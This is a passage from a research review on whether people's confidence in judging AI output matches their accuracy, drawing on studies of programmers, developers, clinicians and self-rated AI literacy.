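A person's general attitude to an AI tool can influence answers that seem specific, as a small example shows. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system for literature reviews, 63 people rated how far they trusted its summaries without further checking and how much time they expected to save. The two ratings correlated at 0.30, although nobody had completed a review and seen how much time the system saved.

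### Differences between tasks and between items

Evaluation confidence also varied with the task. It averaged 4.32 among researchers who described making a plot, compared with 4.07 among the others, and 3.86 among those who described debugging code, compared with 4.19 among the others. Both differences remained after O'Brien and colleagues adjusted for experience. Solo and tool confidence did not vary detectably with the task.

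This is because a wrong colour is visible on a plot, whereas a bug fix can remove the error message and break something else. More than a third of the people who described debugging (31 of 88) said their only check was to run the code, which shows little more than that the message has gone. Their lower confidence may therefore have been sensible. But plots can also mislead, since a graph drawn from wrongly filtered data may look fine.

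The same person's confidence also varies from one piece of output to the next. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students labelled each output as perfect, having minor flaws or having major errors, and rated their confidence in evaluating its accuracy. They labelled 82% of the outputs perfect. The same student's confidence was 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale when they reported minor flaws than when they labelled the output perfect. That estimate rests on few people, because only 25 students used both labels.

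Nobody independently checked whether the outputs were perfect, so if a student missed an error, the output was recorded as perfect and probably received a high confidence rating. Confidence ratings that drop only when a reviewer notices a fault don't help identify the faults she missed. The students also judged outputs on more than correctness. Of the 172 cases in which they reported intervening, 74% involved output that did not suit the project, for instance because it was too generic, and only 17% involved an error.

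### Confidence and the checks people reported

O'Brien and colleagues found no clear evidence that people who check more are more confident in their evaluations. Adding the five most common checks to a model that predicted confidence from experience did not significantly improve it (F(5, 452) = 1.55, p = 0.17). Confidence averaged 4.27 among people who read the code and 4.09 among those who didn't, but because several checks were compared, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The number of checks did not predict confidence any better.

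This evidence is weaker than it may seem. With about 460 people, the correlation between confidence and the number of checks has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.14, not far below the one for experience. Average confidence was also above 4 out of 5, which left little room for careful checkers to rate themselves higher. The independent checks, which should do the most to justify confidence, were too rare for O'Brien and colleagues to test one by one, so their result does not show whether researchers who compared the output with a known answer were more confident than those who only ran the code.

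Lee and colleagues used a broader measure. They surveyed 319 people, recruited through an online platform, who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and each described three tasks. The workers said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 usable examples. By this they mostly meant making sure the work was good, by comparing the output with what they had asked for, looking facts up elsewhere and adapting the text to its purpose. Some also counted setting a clear goal or rewording the prompt.

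Lee and colleagues then estimated how each rating related to the chance of reporting critical thinking, with the other ratings held constant. For a task on which a worker had the average chance of 59%, one more point of tool confidence was associated with a chance of about 42%, one more point of solo confidence with about 65%, and one more point of evaluation confidence with about 66%. The evidence is strong for tool confidence (p < 0.001), but the results for solo and evaluation confidence only just passed the usual threshold after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.026 and p = 0.046). General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the model included confidence in the tool for the task at hand.

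The workers' own explanations fit the numbers. Lee and colleagues found that in 83 of the 319 responses, workers gave trust in the AI or reliance on it as a reason for not thinking critically. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do so, and never considered checking. Others (58) wanted to inspect the output but found it hard, often because they didn't know the subject.

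None of this shows that trusting the tool makes people careless, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does. The influence could run the other way, because someone who examines the output closely may find mistakes and then rate the tool lower. Workers may also trust the tool most on simple tasks, such as correcting spelling, where less effort is sensible.

Evaluation confidence was associated with slightly more critical thinking in one survey and with no more checking in the other. These results are compatible. Lee and colleagues asked people whether they had thought critically, and those who see themselves as careful may both say yes and rate themselves good evaluators. O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks that people wrote down. Lee and colleagues also held tool confidence constant, while O'Brien and colleagues adjusted only for experience. If people who trust themselves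 check more and people who trust the tool check less, the two tendencies could cancel out in a group whose evaluation confidence comes from both.

Akgun and Toker may have had a similar problem, because they combined the three ratings into one score, which averaged out the differences between them. The combined score had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether students reported critical thinking. A score that mixes confidence in oneself with confidence in the tool is unlikely to predict critical thinking well if the two are related to it in opposite directions.

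### What the surveys leave open

Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured whether anyone's verdict was right, so neither survey shows that reviewers are miscalibrated. The more experienced researchers were somewhat surer, but we can't tell from their answers whether they also catch more faults than the others.

The most favourable explanation is that skilled people feel more confident because they are better at judging code. Solo confidence probably reflects skill to some extent, and someone who could write a function has a better idea of where it might go wrong. If so, evaluation confidence should rise with both experience and solo confidence, and it did.

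Tool confidence can also be a good reason for certainty, if the tool has proved reliable. The reviewer described earlier was right in 74% of her acceptances with an AI that was right 70% of the time, and in 96% with one that was right 95% of the time. She is entitled to be surer of an acceptance in the second case, although she is no better at spotting faults. But evaluation confidence is supposed to describe her ability to judge the output, which a better tool does not improve. Some respondents may have interpreted "how confident are you in evaluating this?" as "how confident are you that it was all right?"

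People asked for an example of using AI also choose which one to recall, and they are likely to pick a task on which it helped. This may be why tool confidence was no lower among experienced programmers. O'Brien and colleagues put these questions only to researchers who were using an AI tool, and sent those who had given up on such tools to a different part of the survey. Many respondents would also have known by then that the code had worked, and their ratings can reflect that knowledge, which a reviewer doesn't have when deciding whether to approve a function.

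The accounts of checking are also incomplete. If a researcher wrote only that she looked at the plot, O'Brien and colleagues did not count her as having run the code, though she must have run it to get a plot. They chose this rule to avoid guessing, and they treat their counts as minimums. Other researchers may have overstated their checking. Both kinds of error tend to make a real link between checking and confidence harder to detect.

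Even perfect records of checking might not show that it raises confidence. Suppose every researcher keeps checking until she is about 80% sure. One with an easy task may need one check and one with a hard task four, but both finish equally sure. The number of checks would then be unrelated to final confidence, even though each check made someone surer. To detect the effect, a study would have to measure confidence before and after each check, or assign checks at random.

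The worrying reading is that people trust the tool instead of checking its output, and feel able to judge the output mainly because they expect it to be good. This fits the link between confidence in the tool and confidence in evaluating its output, and the lower rate of critical thinking that Lee and colleagues found among people who trusted the tool with the task. O'Brien and colleagues consider this reading possible but say that their data can't separate it from incomplete reporting, and that both may be partly true. They conclude that a person's confidence should not be used as a substitute for knowing how she checked. That is sound advice under any of these readings, since a manager can simply ask whether somebody ran the code on a case with a known answer.

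Adding a task with known answers would rule out some of these interpretations. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) used one to test a questionnaire about how people think when they use AI, including whether they verify its output and sources. People who scored higher on the questionnaire were also more accurate at checking facts. This gives it some support that neither survey has for its confidence ratings. Self-rated AI literacy needs the same kind of test. Accuracy alone doesn't establish calibration, but for code, Kaufman and colleagues also collected a confidence rating with each verdict.

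## Whether expertise in the subject makes confidence more accurate

The surveys found that researchers with more programming experience were slightly more confident in their ability to judge AI-written code. That extra confidence would be justified if experience also taught them when they were likely to be wrong. *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1977) found that the answer is a qualified yes. Most participants were overconfident on familiar kinds of task, especially participants who performed poorly. People who knew more tended to be more confident, but people were generally rather insensitive to how much they knew. Confidence matched accuracy best when people were right about 80% of the time. Training in an unfamiliar task raised accuracy and brought confidence closer to it.

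Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give typical figures from this period. People were right about 60% of the time when they said they were 70% sure, and about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. When they said they were absolutely certain, they were wrong about one time in five, though they were confident enough to bet money on their answers.

### The hard-easy effect

People are most overconfident on the hardest tasks. Their overconfidence shrinks as tasks get easier, and on very easy tasks they become underconfident. This hard-easy effect makes it difficult to compare experts' calibration with other people's, because the same tasks are easier for experts.

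An invented rule that sets everyone's confidence at 40% plus half of their accuracy, whatever they know, produces the pattern that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described.

| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| 100% | 90% | −10 points |

If the programmer from the first example judges 80% of a set of functions correctly and the chatbot user judges 60% correctly, she will be perfectly calibrated and he will be 10 points overconfident. Both are following the same rule, so this difference doesn't show that she knows her limits and he doesn't. On harder code, where she is right only 60% of the time, she will be 10 points overconfident too.

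The confidence scale contributes to the effect. Someone guessing between two verdicts can't sensibly report less than 50% confidence, so any error in her confidence counts as overconfidence. Someone who is always right should report 100%, so she can only err by being underconfident.

If the programmer's confidence is accurate only because the code is easy for her, it will stop being accurate on unusual and difficult code, where the manager most wants an expert's opinion.

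### Experts who are wrong

There is a good argument that expertise should give people's confidence better resolution, as well as making items easier. Experts would then feel less sure when they are about to go wrong. The argument is that the knowledge people need to do a task is often the knowledge they need to notice a mistake in it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, will write ungrammatical sentences and fail to see what is wrong with them.

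*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* tested whether expertise makes confidence more accurate in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and found only partial support. The experts were generally less overconfident than the nonexperts, and more confident when they were right. But their resolution was about as low as the nonexperts', and they were at least as confident when they were wrong.

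These results are consistent with each other. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 85% in her right answers and 75% in her wrong ones. Her overall confidence is 83%, so she is overconfident by 3 points. A nonexpert is right 60% of the time and 70% confident in every answer, so he is overconfident by 10 points. The expert is better calibrated but more confident when she is wrong, so people who rely on her will encounter fewer mistakes, stated with more confidence on average.

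The study examined people's own choices in their field, not their judgements of AI output. AI output could be harder to judge, because a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

### Programmers judging AI-written assertions

In the experiment cited earlier, Kaufman and colleagues addressed this question more directly by asking programmers to judge text that a language model had written. One of their functions, *common*, takes two lists and returns the items that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1].

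The correct assertion for this function requires every returned item to be in both lists, and the returned list to be sorted and free of repeats. The incorrect assertion works differently:

1. It goes through the first list and keeps each value that is also in the second list and that occurs exactly once in the function's result.
2. It sorts the values it has kept.
3. It requires the function's result to equal that sorted list.

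The assertion counts repeats in the result, where there are none, rather than in the first list, so it doesn't handle repeats as the phrase "exactly once" suggests. With [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the number 1 passes the check twice, so the assertion compares the result with [1, 1] and raises an error when the function correctly returns [1].

Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The two worked examples in the function's description would not have exposed the fault because neither has a repeated value in its first list, so reviewers had to think of that case themselves.

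*Common* produced the largest gap of all the functions, but programmers did not always err towards acceptance. For the function *match_parens*, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one, so most people rejected whichever they saw. Over the whole experiment, programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their accuracy on incorrect assertions was therefore 49%, about what guessing would achieve. Pooling everyone's verdicts gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means they had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, but not much.

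Their confidence did not reflect even that. It stayed at about 4 out of 5 throughout, and was no lower when they accepted a plausible mistake than when they found one. The time they took was more informative. Programmers who rejected an incorrect assertion spent 123 seconds on it on average, while those who wrongly accepted one spent 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong verdicts took about equally long.

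Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience or skill predicted accuracy, but they don't report the same test for confidence. That test would be easy to run, because every verdict came with a confidence rating and they have published their data.

### How the programmers reached their verdicts

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions for five of the functions. They chose the three functions with the largest gaps in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions, and the two with the smallest. Most began by comparing the parts of an assertion with the parts of the description. This works well when the fault is a missing requirement. One function should have checked that its inputs were whole numbers, and a participant noticed at once that the incorrect assertion left out this check.

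The method works badly on *common*, where every requirement appears to be present and the fault lies in how the parts interact. A counterexample would reveal the fault, but people rarely looked for one unless they already suspected a problem. They used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases in which they thought an assertion was wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an earlier suspicion. This may partly explain why confidence was so uninformative, since reviewers who have missed a fault are in much the same state of mind as reviewers who have no fault to find.

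Intuition was less reliable than the other methods. Participants relied on it at least partly in 12 of the 50 responses, and seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when an item is hard, so intuition itself may not cause the errors. Even so, a reviewer who says "it seems right" but can't explain why is giving a useful warning.

Those 11 errors mean the ten programmers were right 78% of the time, while the main group was right less than 60% of the time on the same five functions. Expertise could explain the difference, since nine of the ten had more than five years' experience, but talking through each step to a researcher could equally explain it. All ten also saw accurate explanations with the assertions, whereas most of the main group's items had no accurate explanation. Ten people are also too few to establish whether expertise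 helped.

### Explanations that leave something out

Language models usually explain the code they write, and experts might benefit from the explanation or recognise a bad one. Kaufman and colleagues showed some assertions without a comment and others with one of four kinds of comment: an exact description, one that added a requirement, one that left a requirement out, or one that did both. For the correct assertion about *common*, the incomplete comment included the requirements that the items come from both lists and be sorted, but left out the requirement that they be unique.

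Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Programmers were less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). At that ratio, a programmer who would be right 65% of the time with exact comments would be right about 52% of the time with incomplete ones. Programmers were also more confident with incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005).

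The two results use different comparisons, so they don't establish that incomplete comments made people both more confident and less accurate than any single alternative. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none, which points the same way, but the researchers describe that difference as anecdotal. They also made no overall correction for the number of comparisons, and the accuracy result would be the least likely to hold up under one. The confidence result is firmer. An explanation that omits something can make reviewers feel that they understand the code, but the experiment provides no evidence on whether experienced programmers resist this effect.

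The experiment has other limits. The functions came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems OpenAI wrote to test language models, and most real code is longer and depends on other code. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions and comments. Both models are now years old, and newer ones may make fewer or different mistakes. The programmers were between 18 and 42 years old, with an average age of 27, and all came from universities and software companies in the United States. Two thirds were professional developers, but most had between one and ten years of experience, so the sample represents veterans poorly, though it is a fair sample of people who might be asked to check AI-written code.

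### Developers judging their own work with AI

Expert programmers can also misjudge how well they have worked with an AI. Perry and colleagues found in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

The best-known example, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), tested how AI tools affected the speed of 16 developers who had worked on their own software projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, then decided at random, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could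 use AI tools. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut that time by 20%. AI had actually increased it by 19% on average.

These developers misjudged the effect of the tool, but they could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the time that tasks actually took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. Becker and colleagues say that this makes the developers broadly well calibrated about the relative length of tasks, though in the terms used here it is evidence of resolution.

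The developers' work gave them little chance to learn how AI affected their speed. Years on a project can teach a developer that database changes always take longer than they look, because she sees how long each one takes. But she does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so she never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

The trial did not include inexperienced developers, so it can't show whether expertise made the misjudgement better or worse, but forecasts from other groups offer some evidence. Specialists in machine learning expected AI to cut the time by 38%, and economists expected 39%. The developers, who knew the code, had the smallest error of the three groups, but they too wrongly expected AI to save time. Becker and colleagues also found that AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well, perhaps because the tool had less to add. They warn against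 relying on comparisons like this within such a small sample. The comparison also measures speed rather than how well the developers judged it.

The developers were judging how the work had gone, so the trial also didn't test whether they could tell correct code from incorrect code. Their mistake still shows that long experience in a subject doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about AI-assisted work in it.

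### What METR has found since

The slowdown may be out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second trial that began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), but both intervals include zero change.

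METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept others away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but does not claim to know by how much.

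This means there is no longer good reason to tell a developer that AI slows her down, but it doesn't make her own estimate more reliable. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who had programmed for 12 years on average. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected some difference because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise not have bothered with, such as an interactive display of data that isn't important to the project, and doing such a job in a tenth of the time saves less than it seems to.

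METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have known about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates, or overcorrected them, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, knowing how similar people had gone wrong made the staff's estimates more accurate, which general technical experience had not done.

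Even people who build AI models may be poor judges of how much the models help them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while METR estimated that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures measure different things, because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR also considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Outsiders can't fully check METR's figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR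 had found most informative.

A newer design avoids some of the problems of the second trial by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. With the newer model, Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The study compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either made people than they would have been without AI. This design would be a good way to test people's estimates, because participants can't withhold the tasks they expect AI to do best.

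### Clinicians judging AI advice

Medicine has clear ranks of seniority, and researchers can often compare a clinician's judgement with an established diagnosis. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians who diagnosed autism with and without an AI support system. The clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one.

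The clinicians' confidence did not fall as much as it should have when the system's advice was bad. This matters more than the rise in their average confidence, from 1.09 on the study's scale without the system to 1.33 with it. The researchers call that rise significant, although its p-value of 0.058 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

How much correct advice affected clinicians' accuracy depended on whether they had finished their training (p = 0.031), and the researchers think that inexperienced clinicians have the most to gain from such a system. The result is about accuracy, so it doesn't show that senior clinicians had a better sense of when to doubt their diagnosis.

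*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested how well primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear conditions with and without help from an invented AI. The most experienced group was both the most accurate and the most confident. Participants were also more confident about acute infections, which they diagnosed more accurately, than about healthy eardrums or fluid behind the eardrum. Confidence therefore followed accuracy across both groups and conditions. This is good evidence that confidence carries some information about accuracy, but the most experienced group could still have been overconfident. Factors other than skill also influenced confidence. Men were more confident than women with and without the AI, and the relationship between confidence and performance differed between the sexes.

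Clinicians also reveal something about their certainty when they overrule an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their diagnosis. The table covers cases where their first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The figures for junior residents' rejections are calculated from the study's totals.

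| Clinicians | Accepted the AI's recommendation | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 66% (50 of 76) | 42% (11 of 26) |
| Senior residents | 84% (157 of 187) | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Junior residents | 80% (188 of 236) | 17% (8 of 48) |

The professors were the most willing to overrule the AI, but they were wrong more often than right when they did. The small difference between them and the senior residents is not meaningful, because it rests on only 26 and 30 rejections. The gap between senior and junior residents is much larger and probably real. Some training seems to have helped people choose when to disagree, but there is no sign that further seniority helped. Overruling an AI is only a rough substitute for stated confidence, since a professor may reject advice because she feels responsible for the patient rather than because she is sure.

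Specialists can also avoid following bad advice by ignoring nearly all advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested dermatologists. When their own diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 86% of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they took its advice only 10% of the time. The 86% may therefore not reflect expert judgement, since dermatologists who never changed their minds would have scored 100% and 0%, which is fairly close to these results.

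The researchers compared the dermatologists with members of the public who had classified paintings by period with an AI's help in an earlier study. The public resisted wrong advice less and accepted correct advice more than the dermatologists did. Expertise may explain the difference, but the dermatologists also trusted the AI less, were making more serious decisions and were doing a different task.

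### Where expertise has the most to offer

Experts are worth using where their expertise raises accuracy, as it did for the ear conditions, even if their confidence needs the same correction as everyone else's.

Expertise is also likely to make confidence more accurate when it helps a reviewer see faults. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers had about twice the odds of judging an assertion correctly if it contained a check on a value's type or a simple arithmetic equality, which they could compare directly with the description. An experienced reviewer should be able to see more faults this directly, because she has met more of them before. If she once spent a day debugging repeated values in a list, she may immediately test the assertion about *common* with [1, 1, 2]. Her confidence would then be based on a test rather than on having noticed nothing odd.

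Years of programming are a poor measure of how well someone knows a particular kind of fault. A person can write web pages for ten years and rarely need to consider how an assertion handles repeated values. Even practice in writing assertions did not predict accuracy in the experiment, which counts against the idea that such specific knowledge helps. But most participants had only moderate practice, and few studies of reviewers include enough specialists to test what they can do.

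Experience may also bring a modest benefit that is too small to detect in an experiment with 86 people. If we split the programmers into halves by experience, each half has about 360 verdicts, so the difference between their accuracies has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points. A real rise in accuracy from 59% to 64% would probably go unnoticed. An advantage of 20 points would have been hard to miss, so the result counts against the assumption that any experienced programmer will reliably catch what a beginner overlooks.

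## Whether familiarity with AI tools makes confidence more accurate

Daily use of an AI tool might teach people where that tool goes wrong, which years of experience in a subject do not. A regular user may know that it writes good database queries but sometimes invents software libraries. If he trusts the queries and doubts the libraries, his confidence should match his accuracy better than a newcomer's.

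Familiarity could just as plausibly make confidence less accurate. Regular use makes a tool feel comfortable, and users who miss most of its failures grow more confident without becoming more accurate. Which effect occurs should depend on how often users find out that output they accepted was wrong.

### Errors that users never notice

Experience can mislead users who miss some of a tool's errors. Suppose the chatbot user from the first example has accepted 200 outputs, of which 20 were wrong, and has noticed five of those errors. He would think the tool is wrong 2.5% of the time, but the true rate among the outputs he accepted is 10%. If he is 97.5% sure that the next output he accepts is correct, he is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points.

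More practice does not correct this. After 2,000 acceptances at the same rates, he will have noticed 50 of the 200 errors, and his estimate will still be 2.5%. It will also seem more reliable, because its margin of error will have shrunk from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.7. He has also learned to expect only the errors that are easy to see. He may spot an invented library at once but not know that the tool's merge functions drop customers without a postcode.

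Software students who kept journals for Shakiba and Chaffey reported major errors in only five of 962 outputs, but they could also have missed some. Students who reported minor flaws more often were less confident in their evaluations overall. That fits the argument that people are more confident when they don't notice errors, though the less confident students may simply have received worse output.

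In the first study by Colombatto and colleagues, people could choose whether to see an AI-written plan. Frequent users of generative AI were no more likely to ask for it, but those who did stayed slightly closer to its text (a correlation of 0.16). Each AI plan lacked a key step. People who had seen the AI's version included that step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who had declined it. Neither confidence in oneself nor confidence in the AI predicted who included it. A user who hands in a plan without the step and hears no complaint will remember the tool as having worked.

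### What feedback changes

An experiment on repeated use supports the idea that feedback is what matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Over the first four conversations, it was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest.

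In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The always-right assistant's persuasion rate rose from 80% to 95%.

Without feedback, people did not learn to tell the helpful assistant from the unhelpful one. In a summary of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive.

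Five conversations give people little experience with an AI, and the experiment measured whether people followed the AI rather than how well their confidence matched their accuracy. But an assistant that is always wrong should be unusually easy to detect, whereas a tool that errs once in ten outputs would make no errors in five conversations 59% of the time.

In ordinary work, people find out about some AI errors and not others. Faulty code is obvious when it crashes, but a summary that leaves out one clause of a contract may never cause visible trouble. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, people who had met hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) said they had adjusted their trust to their experience and the task, rather than losing it. They said they checked output carefully in academic and professional work,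 but did little or no checking for everyday questions. If that is accurate, they have learned a good deal about how the tool fails at work but very little about how it fails elsewhere.

Familiar users seem to know that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Compared with people who were not familiar with generative AI, those who called themselves very familiar had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes and 2.3 times the odds of highly trusting its results. Someone who knows when to rely on AI could hold both views, but so could someone who merely believes they would notice its mistakes. Using the tools, as distinct from feeling familiar with them, made no detectable difference to beliefs about mistakes.

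*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent users trusted generative AI more and saw less risk in it. Using it may have made them trust it more, or people who were disappointed may have stopped using it, in which case a survey of current frequent users would leave most of them out.

### Self-rated AI literacy and overestimation

The best-known evidence that knowing about AI doesn't improve self-assessment comes from two studies of logic problems. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 problems from the American Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once before answering each problem, and afterwards estimated how many they had solved correctly. The paper was first a preprint and later appeared in *Computers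 in Human Behavior*, in a volume dated 2026.

| Group | People | Mean score | Mean estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Study 1 had no comparison group of its own, so Fernandes and colleagues used results from an earlier study in which 3,543 people solved the same problems without AI and averaged 9.45. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than people who used it.

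Study 2 had its own group without AI. In case participants in Study 1 had not bothered to think about their estimates, the researchers promised a bonus to anyone whose estimate came close to the true score, though they eventually paid everyone the full £0.50. Participants still overestimated their scores. Those without AI did so by as much as those with it, so AI use did not seem to be the cause. Reports of the research tend to leave out this finding. ChatGPT raised both scores and estimates by about three and a half problems, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

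The researchers measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rate their own technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their ability to apply it in practice. The table shows how each part correlated with overestimation among people who used ChatGPT.

| Part of the questionnaire | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.20 |
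| Critical appraisal | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Practical application | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

The finding therefore comes mostly from technical understanding, which has a small effect. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation. In Study 1, someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding would overestimate by about 4.3 problems, compared with 3.5 for the average participant. Practical application, the part closest to familiarity with the tools, had no detectable link with overestimation.

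Participants who claimed more technical understanding did not score higher. In Study 2, their confidence in individual answers also separated right answers from wrong ones less well (claimed understanding had a correlation of −0.21 with the area under the curve). In Study 1, the correlation was −0.10 and not significant.

In Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, researcher Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". "Brings" is too strong for a correlation between two self-ratings, which may both reflect a high opinion of oneself. Fernandes and colleagues gave the literacy questionnaire only to the people who used ChatGPT, but they could have tested this explanation by also giving it to the group without AI. If self-rated literacy also went with overestimation there, the link would have little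 to do with AI.

They acknowledge that self-report is a weakness, and later work suggests that it is a serious one. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that gave the same people a self-rating questionnaire and a test of AI knowledge. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156, so people's self-ratings were almost unrelated to their test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used a different questionnaire from the one in the logic experiments. But *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) lists the logic experiments' questionnaire, too, among those that measure only people's perceptions of their knowledge. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they managed their use of a chatbot or how well they did on the task.

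Tested knowledge of AI may even lower people's trust in it. Verí describes a study of 800 adults in Israel in which people trusted generative AI less if they scored higher on two kinds of knowledge, about AI's effects on society and about how to tell whether its claims are true. Less trust does not mean better calibration, but the result is a reason not to conclude from the logic experiments that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Those experiments support the narrower conclusion that people who say they understand AI are not better judges of their own results and may be slightly worse.

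### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its critics

The press release and the paper also claim that AI use eliminates the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate themselves the most. In the original 1999 research, people in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, which *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) describes as about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning explained this with the earlier argument about grammar, that noticing a mistake takes the same skill as avoiding it.

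Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if weak performers were no less able than others to judge their own performance, just as the hard-easy effect can appear when everyone sets their confidence by the same rule. If everyone who takes a 20-question test guesses that they got 13 right, those who scored 7 overestimate by 6 and those who scored 16 underestimate by 3.

Regression to the mean adds to the effect. A test score is partly luck, so the bottom quarter contains many people who had a bad day and would do better next time. If they estimate their score from their usual ability, they will seem to have overestimated it. Overestimation is also calculated as the estimate minus the score, so anything that lowers the score raises the overestimate. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an analysis of adult skills in Canada, avoids difference scores for this reason.

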